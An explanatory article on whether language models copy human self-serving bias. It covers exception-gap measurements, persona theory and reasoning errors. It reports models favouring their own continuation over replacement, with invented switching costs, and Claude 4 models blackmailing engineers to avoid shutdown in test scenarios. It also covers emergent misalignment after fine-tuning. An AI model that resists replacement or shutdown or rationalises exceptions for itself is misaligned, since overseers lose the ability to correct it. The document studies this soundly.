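# Whether language models' self-favouring exceptions are copied from human self-serving bias

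## What does it mean to say that a model copied self-serving bias from people?

Researchers have found that many large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, treat a case more leniently when it is their own than when it is someone else's. People also tend to judge, explain or excuse things in ways that favour themselves, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Models learn to predict text from enormous quantities of human writing, so one natural explanation is that they picked up the habit there, and that no interest of their own causes it. There are also competing explanations.

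Suppose a company has a rule that any of its AI agents that fails a monthly security check goes offline until an engineer has reviewed it. The company asks a language model to apply the rule to an agent called Harbor, which has failed by a single point in the busiest week of the quarter. The model recommends taking Harbor offline and adds that the rule would be meaningless if it bent for busy weeks. The company then submits the same facts again, changing only one line of the prompt to tell the model that it is the agent under review. This time the model writes that the failure was marginal, that an interruption would hurt customers, and that the review can wait until Monday.

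A reasonable person could defend either answer, but defending both is much harder. The changed line in the prompt is an identity cue, which tells a model which model or person it is. The difference in treatment is an asymmetry, meaning that the model treats two cases differently when they differ only in whose they are.

### The exception gap

One pair of answers proves little, since models often answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose, then, that a tester writes 100 such pairs, and that the model grants an exception in 40 of its own cases and in 10 of the matched cases of other agents. (These numbers are invented.) The exception gap is the rate in the model's own case minus the rate in the other's case:

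exception gap = 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points

A gap of zero means the model is even-handed, however strict or lax it may be, and a negative gap means it is harder on itself. Suppose the model waived the rule for both agents in 8 pairs, only for itself in 32, only for the other agent in 2, and for neither in 58. The 8 pairs with two waivers add equally to both rates and cancel out, leaving 32 − 2 = 30. The gap is therefore the number of reversals in the model's favour minus the number against it.

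Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a real experiment similar to this one. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace a deployed AI system with a candidate that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model decided every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate, with identical scores. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the deployed system when it was in that role, and replacing it when it was the candidate. Across 23 models from 2024 and 2025, this rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the models exceeded 40%. Biased models invented switching costs and operational risks when they were the deployed system, but dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

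Reversals in the opposite direction were extremely rare, so this rate is close to an exception gap. However, the model has a stake in both roles, whereas in the Harbor example it has a stake in only one. Migliarini's team therefore added a neutral role, in which the model compared two systems unrelated to it. Decisions made as the candidate tended to agree with the neutral verdict. For the most biased models, decisions made as the deployed system agreed with it weakly or not at all, so most of the distortion occurred when the model was the system facing replacement.

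A small gap does not guarantee good judgement either, since a model can be consistently unfair to itself. When the researchers used real test scores and real model names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with weaker reported results.

### What psychologists mean by self-serving bias

The best-measured form of the human bias is in how people explain success and failure. For example, a student might credit her ability when she passes an exam but blame the questions when she fails. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies of this habit, which they define as giving more internal, stable and global causes (ones that affect many areas of life) for good events than for bad ones. The average effect was d = 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.02, according to an honours thesis by Coalson that cites the analysis. The statistic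 d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread. Psychologists conventionally call a d above 0.8 large.

People also spot the bias more readily in others than in themselves. *Self-Serving Bias*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, cites a survey in which 61% of doctors thought gifts from drug companies influenced other doctors, while 16% thought gifts influenced them personally.

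One possible cause of such results is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered toward the conclusion the reasoner wants rather than the one the evidence supports. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard review, separates two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, and they generally work harder and make fewer of the usual errors. For instance, participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and searches memory for beliefs and rules that support it. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may recall her successes more easily than her failures, without noticing that her search was one-sided.

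Kunda's central point is that people do not believe a conclusion just because they want to. They try to build an argument that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot, they often give the conclusion up. To rationalize is to build such an argument for a conclusion one has already reached on other grounds. In the Harbor example, the busy week is the sort of material used in such an argument, a true and relevant fact that the model could have mentioned in both cases but mentioned in only one.

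The closest human parallel to the exception gap comes from research on moral hypocrisy. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes two ways psychologists measure it. One compares what people condemn with what they do, and the other compares how they judge their own act with how they judge the same act by someone else. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) used the first method. Participants divided a pleasant task and a dull one between themselves and a stranger, and in the opening study 16 of 20 took the pleasant one. In a variant that offered a coin, half of the 20 participants flipped it, and 9 of those 10 still got the pleasant task, a result a fair coin would produce about 1% of the time.

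In 2007, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno of Northeastern University compared how people judge themselves and others. Participants had to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger: a 10-minute photo game, and 45 minutes of logic puzzles and tedious mental rotation (Jones, 2011). They could choose who did which task or let a random procedure decide. About 88% gave themselves the easy task without using the random procedure (Northeastern University, 2007). They rated their own fairness an average of 4 on a seven-point scale, while people who watched a stranger make the same choice rated the stranger's fairness 3.

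That one-point difference is the human counterpart of the 30 points in the example, but the finding is less robust than its fame suggests. The 2007 study had 76 participants. It also reported that people extend their leniency to members of their own group, even when all the group shares is a tendency to overestimate dots. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the study online with 610 people and did not reproduce the original findings. Leaving aside those who volunteered for the harder task, participants generally rated members of the other group as no less fair than themselves, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. A companion experiment with Democrats and Republicans did find harsher judgement of the other side. The human double standard therefore seems to depend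 a good deal on who the other party is, so anyone comparing a model with human bias has to specify which version of the bias they mean.

Two studies also give some evidence on where the leniency comes from. In a follow-up experiment, Valdesolo and DeSteno asked some participants to hold a string of digits in memory while they judged, and these participants rated their own selfish choice as harshly as a stranger's (as described by Northeastern University, 2008). The researchers concluded that people also react badly to their own unfairness, but then reason their way out of the reaction. Sun, Yang and colleagues (*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, 2025) found the same effect with 150 Chinese undergraduates. They subtracted each person's leniency toward others from their leniency toward themselves. This is the exception gap, measured with ratings instead of rates. It averaged 0.495 in the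 control group and 0.030 among people memorising a complicated string, but 1.005 among people who had just finished a draining attention task. If making excuses took effort, tired people should have made fewer of them, so effort is at best part of the explanation.

### How a language model comes to be

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next piece more probable. The collection includes confessions, court transcripts, quarrels and apologies, and to predict such text well, the model has to capture, in some form, when people make excuses and for whom.

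A base model is a model that has only been pretrained, and it continues documents. Given the opening of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, it will write the assistant's next line. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes that a base model can therefore already serve as a rudimentary chatbot.

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, using examples, human preferences or rewards. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) describes how two companies' methods differ. OpenAI pioneered training on data about which of several responses human raters prefer. Anthropic has its models criticise and revise their own answers using written principles, then trains them further on preferences that an AI generates. Newer models also receive rewards for solving problems correctly.

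A persona is a character, human or not, whose way of writing and thinking a model can reproduce. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, which speaks in the model's turns of a conversation. If so, the agent that pleads for itself in the example is a character, and "the model's own case" means the Assistant's case. It is a separate question whether the program that produces the character could have a stake of its own.

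### Four explanations of the same 30 points

According to the imitation account, a model's self-favouring asymmetries are copied from self-serving patterns in human text. On this view, the model excuses itself because, in the text it learned from, people in that position tend to excuse themselves.

On the interest account, the model grants itself the exception because doing so serves something it pursues for itself, such as its continued operation or its goals.

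On the later-training account, the cause is post-training data or rewards, so the pattern could be absent from the base model and still appear in the finished assistant.

According to the artefact account, the gap comes from the wording, order or familiarity of the text and has nothing to do with a self. If so, rephrasing the text without changing whose case it is would open or close the gap.

Each of these explanations can produce the 40% against 10% result in the Harbor example. For a model trained on thousands of human excuses, "it was a very busy week" is a likely continuation when the text addresses the accused, and a lecture on rules is a likely continuation when the text addresses a judge. A model that favours its own operation has a reason to avoid going offline, and the busy week is the best argument available. Post-training may instead have rewarded the model for finishing its tasks.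 An offline agent finishes nothing, so training may have favoured whatever reasoning keeps work going, without any human example or general concern for survival. The result could also be an artefact of the prompts. Perhaps the own-case prompt addresses the model as "you", while the other prompt uses the unfamiliar name Harbor, and the model is more lenient in conversation than in formal reports about third parties.

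None of the four accounts is far-fetched. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) supports the imitation account with a model of human thought in which completing patterns is enough to produce motivated reasoning. When a politically committed person sees numbers that threaten their side, their active political identity leads them to think that the reasoning so far must contain a flaw. If that is even roughly right about people, a text predictor could do the same without wanting anything. For the interest account, Migliarini and colleagues start from an old theoretical argument that a system can rarely achieve its goals after someone has switched it off, so capable systems with almost any goal have reason to keep running.

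Their results also give some support to the two remaining accounts. Two versions of Qwen3-30B with the same base model but different post-training scored 76.6% and 33.2%, so post-training moved the result by 43 points. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) also reports that training by reward can increase motivated reasoning. When the two systems' scores were close, the neutral judge often chose to keep the old system too, so part of what looks like self-protection in the deployed role is an ordinary preference for the status quo.

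The 30 points could have more than one cause. For example, ten might come from phrasing and the rest from a copied habit that later training amplified.

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when critics argued that every study said to demonstrate motivated reasoning could also be explained without a motive. People might credit themselves for success because their existing beliefs made that explanation seem more plausible. Kunda recounts that some theorists concluded the dispute could not be resolved, but she instead asked how a motive would change the steps of reasoning. Researchers who study language models can also alter a model's training or apparent identity, which nobody can do with human subjects, and look for cases where the accounts predict different gaps.

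The dispute is also a reason to choose words carefully. Motivated reasoning by definition needs a reasoner who wants something, so applying the term in its full sense to a model's excuse assumes part of what defenders of the interest account have to show. The term "exception gap" avoids this assumption because it describes only what the model did.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Models copied self-serving bias from people" contains at least three claims, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

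The weakest claim is that models show the asymmetry at all. Testing this requires matched cases and a count, and Migliarini's team supplies both for decisions about replacement. They say explicitly that their measure captures what models choose under constraint and does not establish their underlying motives.

A stronger claim is that the asymmetry resembles the human one. Here the results point in different directions. Vitali and Banaji gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked how likely each was to be the doctor. Like people, the models used the base rates of men and women in these jobs. Like people, and to a greater extent, they then condemned a person who had reasoned in the same way. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, put ten models through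 four earlier experiments on political reasoning and found no strong positive correlation with the human results for any of them. (They call their models "base LLMs", but they mean models without an assigned persona, which is not the sense of "base model" above.)

The replacement experiment also provides evidence both for and against copying. Models reversed themselves most when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, where a plausible excuse is easiest to find, much as Kunda's account of people would predict. Yet switching off Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning roughly doubled its rate of self-favouring reversals, from 41.6% to 85.6%, whereas hampering people's reasoning in the digit-string experiments made the double standard disappear. The two interventions differ, and a model that reasons at length may also detect that it is being tested. Still, a faithful copy of the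 human process should probably not respond in the opposite direction.

The strongest claim is that the asymmetry came from human text. Resemblance alone cannot establish this, because rewards in post-training could produce excuses that look human without any copying. Even an origin in human text would not quite be enough for the imitation account, because people also write stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that learned self-protection from those stories would have copied a fictional robot's behaviour rather than a human bias.

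Researchers also conflate these claims. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models attach positive words to whichever model the prompt says they are. They call the result an "uncanny mimicry of human self-love", which implies that the preference has a human source. But their experiments varied the identity in the prompt and not the training text, so they provide much more evidence about what triggers the preference than about where the model got it.

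## How could learning to predict text teach a model to favour itself?

Pretraining offers a simple explanation of how a model could copy self-serving bias from people. A model that learns to predict what people write also learns how they write about themselves, including how they excuse themselves. It is less clear whether this habit would survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant, or what exactly the assistant would inherit.

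### Training toward the text's own frequencies

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is close to zero when that probability was high and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which is called cross-entropy.

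This measure has exactly one minimum, which a model reaches when its probabilities equal the text's own frequencies in every context the text contains. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state this well-known property in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*.

Suppose the training text has equal numbers of passages that open with "I broke the rule" and "he broke the rule". An excuse follows "I broke the rule" in 60% of cases and "he broke the rule" in 30%. (These numbers are invented.) If the model gives an excuse probability p after "I broke the rule", its average penalty there is

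−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. The same calculation for "he broke the rule" gives 0.3, so the best predictor reproduces the 30-point gap exactly. An even-handed model that put the probability at 45% in both cases would have an average penalty of 0.688, compared with 0.642 for the model that copies the gap. Because training reduces the penalty, it would push the even-handed model towards copying the gap.

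The "I" in a passage refers to whoever wrote it, and nothing in this calculation refers to the model or to anything it might want. If people excused others more readily than themselves, the best predictor would reproduce that pattern instead.

Saunshi and colleagues point out that real models only approximate the minimum, because training is imperfect, data are finite and a model cannot represent every possible distribution. A more important limit for the imitation account is that the result applies only to contexts that occur in the text. Few documents describe an AI agent called Harbor that has failed a security check by one point, so what the model writes about Harbor depends on how it generalizes from other passages, which the result does not cover.

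### Is published text self-serving?

The 60% and 30% were invented, so we need evidence that real text leans the same way. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) collected sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" from four large web datasets that developers commonly use for pretraining. An automatic classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 69% higher after "They are".

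Fifty-six models also completed the same two openings. The tilt toward "we" was statistically indistinguishable from the human average in 44 of them, and the tilt against "they" was in 42. The cross-entropy argument predicts this kind of match.

However, warmth toward one's own group differs from leniency after a fault, and sentiment measures both only crudely. In the study, a small model called BLOOM-1.1B wrote a sentence apologising for an inconvenience but declining to change the terms that caused it. The classifier marked the sentence as negative, so it counted as evidence against a bias toward "we", although a customer who received it might well call it an excuse.

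Studies of how people explain results are more relevant. Lau and Russell's 1980 study, summarised by the teaching site Psychology Rocks (2017), compared sportswriters' articles in American newspapers with interviews given by football coaches and players. The coaches and players tended to credit wins to their own effort and talent, and to blame defeats on injuries, the weather or foul play. A single sports page can therefore contain a player's flattering explanation and a reporter's more detached one. To predict both, a model has to keep track of who is speaking and whose result they are explaining.

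Companies do something similar in their annual reports. Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, studied the causal reasoning in these reports. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated their study with letters to shareholders from 208 Singapore reports and found the same general self-serving pattern.

Tsang adds that the original data do not settle why managers write this way. Psychologists had the same dispute in the 1970s, over whether people need a motive to give such explanations. The answer matters a great deal for the psychology of managers but much less for a text predictor, which learns whatever slant the letters have, even if no writer had a self-serving motive.

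Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied 18 years of chief executives' explanations to shareholders and found that managements of firms with unstable results claimed more responsibility than those of stable firms, for bad outcomes as well as good ones. The managements of the unstable firms also seemed reluctant to blame events beyond their control. Salancik and Meindl think these managers wanted to appear in control. If so, accepting blame can also serve the person who accepts it, and a model that copied such explanations might look strict with itself when measured by the exception gap.

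Public text also contains sincere apologies, modest acceptance speeches and a lot of scorn for hypocrites, but these don't necessarily cancel out the excuses. People usually aim the scorn at someone else, so text by writers who excuse themselves and denounce others for doing the same would teach a model both habits. Vitali and Banaji's models behaved somewhat like this when they used base rates and then condemned a person who had used them.

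The relevant number is how often excuses occur in passages that resemble the case at hand. None of these studies measured it for people who admit breaking a rule. They make it reasonable to expect a self-serving bias in some kinds of public writing, particularly where a speaker is explaining a result, but they give no reason to expect it everywhere.

### One model, many characters

An average such as 60% also hides differences between people, some of whom excuse themselves constantly and others hardly ever. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next. Working out who is speaking makes the next sentence easier to predict, so pretraining rewards a model for learning many personas and inferring which one is speaking.

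*PICLe* (2024), which presents a method for bringing out a chosen persona, writes the model's output as a weighted sum over all of them. In simplified form:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over personas of [share of the persona, given the prompt] × [P(answer | prompt, persona)]

The shares add up to 1, and the prompt changes them. A document that opens with "Dear shareholders" raises the share of executives and lowers the share of teenagers.

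Consider a model with only three characters. The excuser grants an exception in 85% of his own cases and 30% of other people's. The stickler grants one in 20% of cases, whoever is involved. The penitent is harder on herself, with 30% for her own cases and 60% for others'. Different shares give very different gaps:

| Excuser / stickler / penitent | Own case | Other's case | Exception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
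| 60% / 30% / 10% | 60% | 30% | +30 points |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 35% | 30% | +5 points |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 32.5% | 45% | −12.5 points |

The top row reproduces the earlier example, since 0.6 × 85 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 60. The characters are the same in every row. A base model could therefore learn every human excuse in its training text and still produce an assistant with almost no gap, if post-training mostly brought out the stickler.

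This table assumes that the shares stay the same whether the case is the model's own or another's. If the prompt shifts them, a gap can appear even when no character has a double standard. For example, a pleader might grant exceptions to everyone 60% of the time, and a judge 10% of the time. Telling the model that it is the agent under review might bring the pleader's share to 80%, which gives a rate of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50%. Asking it to rule on Harbor might bring the judge's share to 80%, which gives a rate of 20% and again a gap of 30 points.

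Marks and colleagues describe a similar possibility for lying. Developers might train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020, and then no character would be lying. A double standard that arose this way would still come from human text, because the model learned both the pleader and the judge from it. But it would not be a copy of self-serving bias, since neither of them favours himself. One way to check would be to ask the model to act as Harbor's advocate. If it became as lenient with Harbor as with itself, its role would explain the double standard better than its identity would.

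### How "I" comes to mean the Assistant

In pretraining text, "I" can refer to anyone, but post-training consists almost entirely of conversations between a user and the Assistant, so the "I" that developers reward and correct there refers to a single character. The persona selection model is a theory of how this training affects a language model.

Its two claims are that pretraining gives a model many characters, based on real people, fiction and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who do not present the idea as original, say developers should ask of every training example what sort of character would give this answer in this situation. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

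The theory explains some results that otherwise look bizarre. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the best-known case. Researchers fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this behaviour disappeared. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes them for a class, and the model seems to have generalized accordingly.

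Another experiment is closer to the question of copying. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin's responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Training on descriptions of a speaker's behaviour was enough to change how the model behaved when it took that speaker's role.

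Marks and colleagues also cite behaviour that nobody is likely to have trained deliberately. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. The Assistant apparently draws on both human characters and machines from fiction or speculation, depending on the context.

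Further evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies the numerical activity inside a network. Researchers found a pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o that is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern increased the misbehaviour that followed narrow fine-tuning, and weakening it reduced that misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* located a small set of persona-related directions in a model's activity before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

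In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and compared their internal activity. It varied most along a direction with ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, and the Assistant was close to the consultants' end. Base models already had a corresponding direction. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist, consultant or similar helper would. The direction seems to have become associated with being an AI later, in post-training.

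In two of the three models, the narcissist was among the roles least like the Assistant. Even if this means that post-training screens out narcissistic characters, it may not screen out self-serving bias, because people who aren't narcissists have it too. The doctors who thought that gifts influenced only their colleagues, and the managers who write letters to shareholders, are the kind of helpful or competent professionals the Assistant resembles.

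Marks and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may recognise patterns a model reuses from pretraining more easily than patterns it learned afterwards. If so, the interpretability evidence would overstate how much is reused. Some features appear only in post-trained models. In one study, they made up less than 1% of features, but they often concerned refusals or questions about the model's emotions. Those topics bear closely on the model itself, so even a small share of features could matter here.

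*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and coherent. If so, changing the shares is only part of what the fine-tuning does. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no persona. The experiments above make it plausible that the Assistant could inherit a human trait, but none tested whether a model excuses itself, so they don't show that it inherited self-serving bias.

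### Would a human habit reach the Assistant?

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested inheritance directly, using habits the researchers invented. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful adviser, who then starts slipping harmful suggestions into friendly advice. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

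In a second experiment, the narration in a set of stories hinted, only through body language, that an adviser disliked working on spreadsheets, although he gave good advice about them. After these stories, the Assistant in another model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories about an adviser who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. People seldom say that they judge themselves by a softer standard, so a model that copied self-serving bias would probably have to learn it from similarly unspoken cues.

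The Assistant picked up habits more readily from some characters than from others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about half of the test conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about a tenth. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. Characters also passed on a quirk at a rate of 49.6% when a cup or sweatshirt in the story linked them to a university like Yale or Stanford, compared with 21.7% for less prestigious universities.

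A pleasant persona may not keep human bias out. If this pattern holds for excuses, the Assistant would be most likely to learn them from polite, knowledgeable people who sound reasonable when they explain poor quarterly results.

These results also complicate the persona selection model. The stories were about other people, so they gave the model no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and talking about bees is not typical of any recognisable type of person. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that when a conversation puts the model in an internal state like the one that preceded a behaviour in the stories, it produces the same behaviour. On this view, the Assistant might excuse itself because its situation resembles those in which people made excuses, even if making excuses is not part of its general character.

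The evidence has one serious gap. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents did not reliably produce broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs that a model had generated from the same content did. In *Story Imprinting*, models also wrote the stories, and most of the training presented each story as the Assistant's reply to a request. Transfer was substantially weaker when the researchers trained a base model on a mixture closer to ordinary pretraining data.

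So the clearest demonstrations of transfer use machine-written text, not the human writing that the imitation account is about. That account may still hold, because pretraining involves vastly more human writing than any of these experiments, and a weak effect per document could add up. But the 16% is not an estimate of how training on ordinary human text affects a model.

### Three different things a model could learn

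Even if the transfer works, a model could learn things from human text other than "people favour themselves". It could learn to favour whatever "I" refers to, as the cross-entropy example suggests. It could learn to favour humans over machines, because humans wrote nearly all of its training text and rarely include computers when they write "we". Or it could learn to act like the machines in fiction that resist being switched off.

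These lessons lead to different behaviour. Consider a model that must decide whether to excuse a late report or grant a reprieve from shutdown, in its own case and in a matched case of someone else's. In its pure form, each lesson predicts the following exception gaps:

| The model's role and the other party | At stake | Favours "I" | Favours humans | Acts like a fictional machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
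| AI agent, compared with another AI agent | Shutdown | Positive | None | Positive |
| AI agent, compared with another AI agent | Late report | Positive | None | None |
| AI agent, compared with a human employee | Late report | Positive | Negative | None |
| Human employee, compared with an AI agent | Late report | Positive | Positive | None |
| Human employee, compared with another human | Late report | Positive | None | None |

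A preference for humans cannot by itself explain the results of Migliarini's team, because their scenarios set one AI system against another. However, an Assistant that writes about "our ancestors" may sometimes place itself among humans, and its preference for humans would then look like a preference for itself.

The other two lessons both have some support. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated which training passages most affected particular outputs. In one output, an early version of Anthropic's assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the passages that most influenced this output were largely science fiction about lifelike AIs, many of which wanted to preserve themselves. But one highly influential passage was about a human struggling to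 survive in a desert.

A single answer therefore seems to have drawn on text about both robots and people. The researchers found no nearly identical sentences in the training text, so the model was imitating something more abstract than wording. This evidence comes from only a handful of examples, and the method estimates the effect of small changes around the finished model rather than rerunning all of training.

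*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives fiction a larger role. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had covered such situations poorly, so the models fell back on expectations about AI learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This fits the idea that training adds a specific character on top of a more generic fictional AI. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehaviour.

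However, *Story Imprinting* reports that in preliminary experiments, characters' habits did not transfer significantly more from stories about AI characters than from stories about human ones. If that result holds up, the Assistant could learn to make excuses just as well from human characters as from AI ones. Lehr's team found that models attach positive words to whichever model the prompt says they are, which also fits a preference for "I".

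The models' excuses are another hint. When Migliarini's models faced replacement, they warned of switching costs and operational risks, which sounds more like a manager defending a budget than a fictional AI such as HAL 9000. But the scenarios were about corporate decisions, and a fictional AI in that setting might well talk the same way. The late report by a human employee is a cleaner case because it involves no machine and no threat of shutdown. Of the three lessons, only a preference for "I" predicts a gap there.

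## Do models reproduce human errors of reasoning?

One argument for the imitation account is that language models make many of the same reasoning mistakes as people. If a model has absorbed human mistakes in logic, it may well have absorbed human excuses too. The best-studied of these mistakes is the content effect, in which the subject of a problem affects how well someone reasons about it, even when its logical form stays the same. Models show content effects too, though the best ones show almost none on some tests. But these shared mistakes are much weaker evidence that models copy self-serving bias than they seem to be.

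### Two syllogisms and four cards

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion would have to be true whenever the premises were, even if they are actually false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use this example:

All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats.

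The conclusion is absurd, but the argument is valid. If both premises were true, every canine would be both a cat and a dog, so as long as there are any canines, some dogs are cats. Compare an example adapted from Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*:

All students read. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.

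The argument "All students are readers; some readers write essays; therefore some students write essays" has an obviously true conclusion, but it is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be people who aren't students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the same form but changes the conclusion to "some students are professors", and people are much less likely to call that version valid. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

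The other classic example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since only a D paired with some other number would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but many more choose the 3 than the 7, even though nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of participants typically get an abstract version right.

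Now suppose the cards stand for people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Far more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

### The first comparison of models with people

Lampinen, Dasgupta and their colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released their study in 2022 and published it in 2024. They wrote new problems so that models could not simply recall the answers, and gave the same problems to nearly 1,000 people in the UK. The problems included syllogisms, the Wason task and a simpler test of comparisons. One comparison item began "If puddles are bigger than seas" and asked whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. The published version covers three base models (Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2) and two models with post-training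 (Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5).

People and models were mostly right on the comparisons, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Their main mistake was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable.

On the Wason task, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance only when the rule was realistic. Models were generally more accurate than people and showed larger content effects, although the advantage for realistic rules was only marginally significant in two of the five models.

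On comparisons and syllogisms, models also tended to fail on the same individual problems as people, even among problems of the same type. Lampinen and colleagues measured each model's confidence as the difference in log-probability between its top two answers. On those two tasks, models were more confident about problems that people answered faster, even after allowing for the type of problem and whether the answer was right. The link was clear for comparisons but only just significant for syllogisms, and the researchers found none on the Wason task.

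A better explanation for this last finding than copying is that the same problems are hard for both people and models, which might happen for several reasons. A model could hardly have copied response times, because written text rarely records how long someone took to answer a logic puzzle.

Models' errors on the Wason task also differed from people's. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentioned. Models did so less often, and more often chose a card to which the rule did not apply, such as the F in Wason's version.

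### How a model confuses "valid" with "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause inside ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types of premise pair, with believable and unbelievable conclusions. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it judged validity with the following accuracy:

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
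|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Their measure of the content effect averages the benefit of a believable conclusion in valid arguments and the benefit of an unbelievable one in invalid arguments:

content effect = ½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 percentage points

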